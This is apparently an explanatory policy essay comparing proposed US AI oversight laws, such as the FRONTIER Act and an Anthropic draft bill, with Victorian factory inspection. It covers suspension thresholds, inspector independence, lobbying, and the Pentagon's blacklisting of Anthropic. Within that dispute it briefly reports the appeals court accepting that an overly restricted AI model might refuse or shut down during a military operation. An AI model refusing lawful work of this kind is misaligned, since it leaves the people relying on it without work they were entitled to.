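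Anthropic's draft would put the Commerce Department in the same position as the factory inspectors after 1844, who could act against an owner only if a magistrate agreed. Federal judges are much less likely than Lancashire magistrates were to be in the same business as the defendant, but their lack of technical knowledge would make these cases difficult. A judge with no duty to defer to anyone would have to decide within days whether a model was about to cause a disaster, after hearing the government's experts contradict the company's.

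Letting technical experts decide would create the same kind of conflict of interest that made Leonard Horner distrust the fencing arbitrators, who sold machinery to mill owners. Many people qualified to judge a frontier model work for a developer, used to, or hope to.

The FRONTIER Act's sequence seems better. An official can suspend a model on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order expires after 45 days. A 90-day order requires a written finding, and each renewal requires a new one. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the official must justify the order, and can then go to court. Experts would be most useful at that hearing, as advisers to the judge, if they had no financial ties to any developer.

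A suspension is worthwhile if the probability the official assigns to disaster, multiplied by the damage, exceeds the cost of suspending. In the earlier example, a 45-day suspension would cost the developer about $620 million in revenue. Suppose losses to customers bring the total cost to $1 billion.

| Damage if the disaster happens | Probability above which suspension is worthwhile |
| --- | --- |
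| $2 billion | 50% |
| $20 billion | 5% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% |

If a court demanded proof that disaster was more likely than not, that standard would thus be roughly right for damage of $2 billion, but far too high for anything much worse. The word "imminent" in both bills could lead judges towards such a standard.

The calculation also shows how an official could abuse the power, and why expiry dates and hearings matter. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, so an official who disliked a company could always claim to see one.

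### Protecting inspectors from the companies

The mill owners' National Association spent just over £1,500 on its campaign, enough to pay one inspector for about eighteen months. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws, with more than $100 million. At the middle pay estimate above, that would fund six 18-person supervision teams for about eighteen months. The fund's first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

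The AI industry is divided over regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Anthropic had also endorsed California's SB 53, which it said would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. The largest mill owners came to support the Factory Acts for a similar reason, since a law that requires what a company already does mainly raises its competitors' costs.

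AI companies exert much of their influence on the details of regulation, as factory owners did in the 1850s. An early version of California's SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the computing threshold. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* reports that legislators removed that clause in 2024 after technology firms objected. In 2026 industry critics attacked the "aggressive auditing regime" in an early draft of the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

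Anthropic's position also changed. Quartz (2026) reported that in June the company wanted state laws to remain unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposals. The draft it circulated in September would have overridden those laws and set a federal standard that critics considered weak. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the company's proposals that did not include everything it wanted. Either way, Anthropic was helping to write the powers of inspectors it may one day face.

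Inspectors cannot stop companies from lobbying, and in a democracy they should not be able to. So they need protection from a lobbied minister who might dismiss them, cut their budget or keep their findings secret.

**Tenure.** Horner served at the Crown's pleasure and kept his post because two ministers chose not to dismiss him. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, and the sponsors' summary mentions no fixed term. Congress might not be able to give the post much more protection, because in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a law that protected the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a financial regulator, from dismissal at will. Ordinary inspectors can have stronger protection than their chief, so a law should let them record their findings without the chief's approval.

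**Budget.** The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of yearly votes in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2024. But in 2025 an acting head chosen by the president declined to draw the next instalment. To prevent this, the law would need to fix the amount of a levy on developers and make its payment to the inspectorate automatic.

**Published reports** protected Horner best, and they would probably protect AI inspectors best too. The FRONTIER Act would require a report to Congress every six months, the same interval as in 1833. But the report would cover only the use of emergency orders, so it would contain little about dangers the Secretary had decided not to act on. Inspectors should report on each developer under their own names, listing the requests the developer refused and any recommendations their superiors rejected.

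The AI Office also needs its inspectors' findings to be published. The European Commission decides whether to fine American developers, and it also negotiates trade with the American government. If it dropped a case for the sake of a trade deal, an inspector's published finding would at least let the European Parliament ask why.

### Protecting the companies from the government

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows the opposite danger. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to describe what followed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered it to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar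 terms, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared its models a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered their removal within 180 days.

The government went well beyond cancelling a contract. It told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars.

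Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so two courts heard the case, and they disagreed.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| Was it retaliation for the company's views? | Yes | No |
| The government's evidence | "Slim" | "Ample support" |

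San Francisco judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim" in the opening of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She also blocked the wider bans on agencies and contractors. The appeals court majority accepted that an overly restricted AI model might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

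The Pentagon had a real concern, because an army cannot plan around a tool that may refuse to work. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. But the Pentagon could have met that concern by buying another model, as Anthropic's lawyer said at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A ban on unrelated business does not make a military system more reliable, so it looks more like punishment.

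On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gave the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

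The Pentagon acted as a customer, without an inspector's powers. A government that could also demand a company's secrets and suspend its models would have more ways to punish it. The Trump administration moved partway in this direction earlier in 2026, when it sent Anthropic an export-control directive and the company took its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to stop models quickly, but he calls that episode ad hoc and damaging, and prefers a formal procedure that a company can challenge.

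Hashim sees the leaked bill as an attempt by a company to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. That would explain why the draft made the department go through a court to act against a model. The motive is understandable, but the requirement would also protect a developer whose model really was dangerous.

Several narrower rules would address the fear more directly. A law could forbid the inspectorate to share what it learns with departments that buy AI, except to warn them of a danger. It could require written reasons and evidence for every order. It could also let the company respond before the order takes effect or, in an emergency, within days afterward. Finally, it could bar officials from considering a company's political views or its refusal of a government contract.

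Under the FRONTIER Act, emergency orders would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would not have helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon gave a different reason. Congress would have to amend the procurement laws to prevent that kind of abuse.

Some safeguards protect against both undue leniency and undue harshness. An inspector whom a minister cannot easily remove can refuse to go easy on the minister's friends or to pursue the minister's enemies. Publishing the reasons for decisions also helps, because it lets outsiders compare how the government treated two companies that did the same thing.

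### Rich firms, state secrets and irreversible harm

Britain had thousands of mill owners, and most had little influence outside their own districts. There are only a handful of frontier developers, each with far more money than its inspectors. That wealth strengthens the case for fines that grow with revenue. The case for published reports is also stronger, because journalists can follow six companies much more closely than 3,000 mills. Horner's early prosecutions in Lancashire are a weaker precedent, because there are few other developers for a prosecution to deter. Closing one mill would have hurt only its own town, but a government may be reluctant to suspend a company on which much of its economy depends.

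Unlike mill owners, AI developers also have secrets that matter to national defence, and the government is both their customer and their protector against foreign spies. Some findings about cyberattacks or weapons must stay secret, so publicity will protect AI inspectors less than it protected Horner. A law could require inspectors to send the secret findings to a legislative committee that includes opposition members, so that a minister could not suppress them.

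The tie to national security also strengthens the case for keeping inspectors separate from the rest of government. Mill workers had reason to be wary of inspectors who answered to the minister for public order, and an AI company may be just as wary of one who reports to the department that buys its models or has blacklisted it.

The greatest difference from factory inspection is the possibility of irreversible harm. Factory enforcement relied on repetition, since inspectors could return and prosecute again, and Parliament could amend the law after accidents and lost cases. If a model helps someone release a deadly virus, a second prosecution may be useless. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue more generally that occasional oversight does not equip regulators to intervene when an agent acts on its own.

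A later fine also cannot deter the worst harms, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion considers a release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million, a twentieth of the expected damage. If the release would earn it $1 billion, the company expects to gain by taking the risk, even if a court would certainly take everything it owned after a disaster.

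For dangers of this size, the steamboat law of 1852 is a better guide than the Factory Acts. Inspectors tested a boiler before it carried passengers, rather than fining the owner after it exploded. An AI inspectorate needs similar power to require a test before release, and to stop a model at once if new evidence of danger appears. It should also punish a developer for skipping the test, whether or not harm follows, since a developer that skips a test again can be prosecuted again.

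Most violations that inspectors find will be less serious, such as a late report or an incomplete log. For these, Horner's practice of accepting a first promise to comply, then prosecuting if it was broken, still makes sense.
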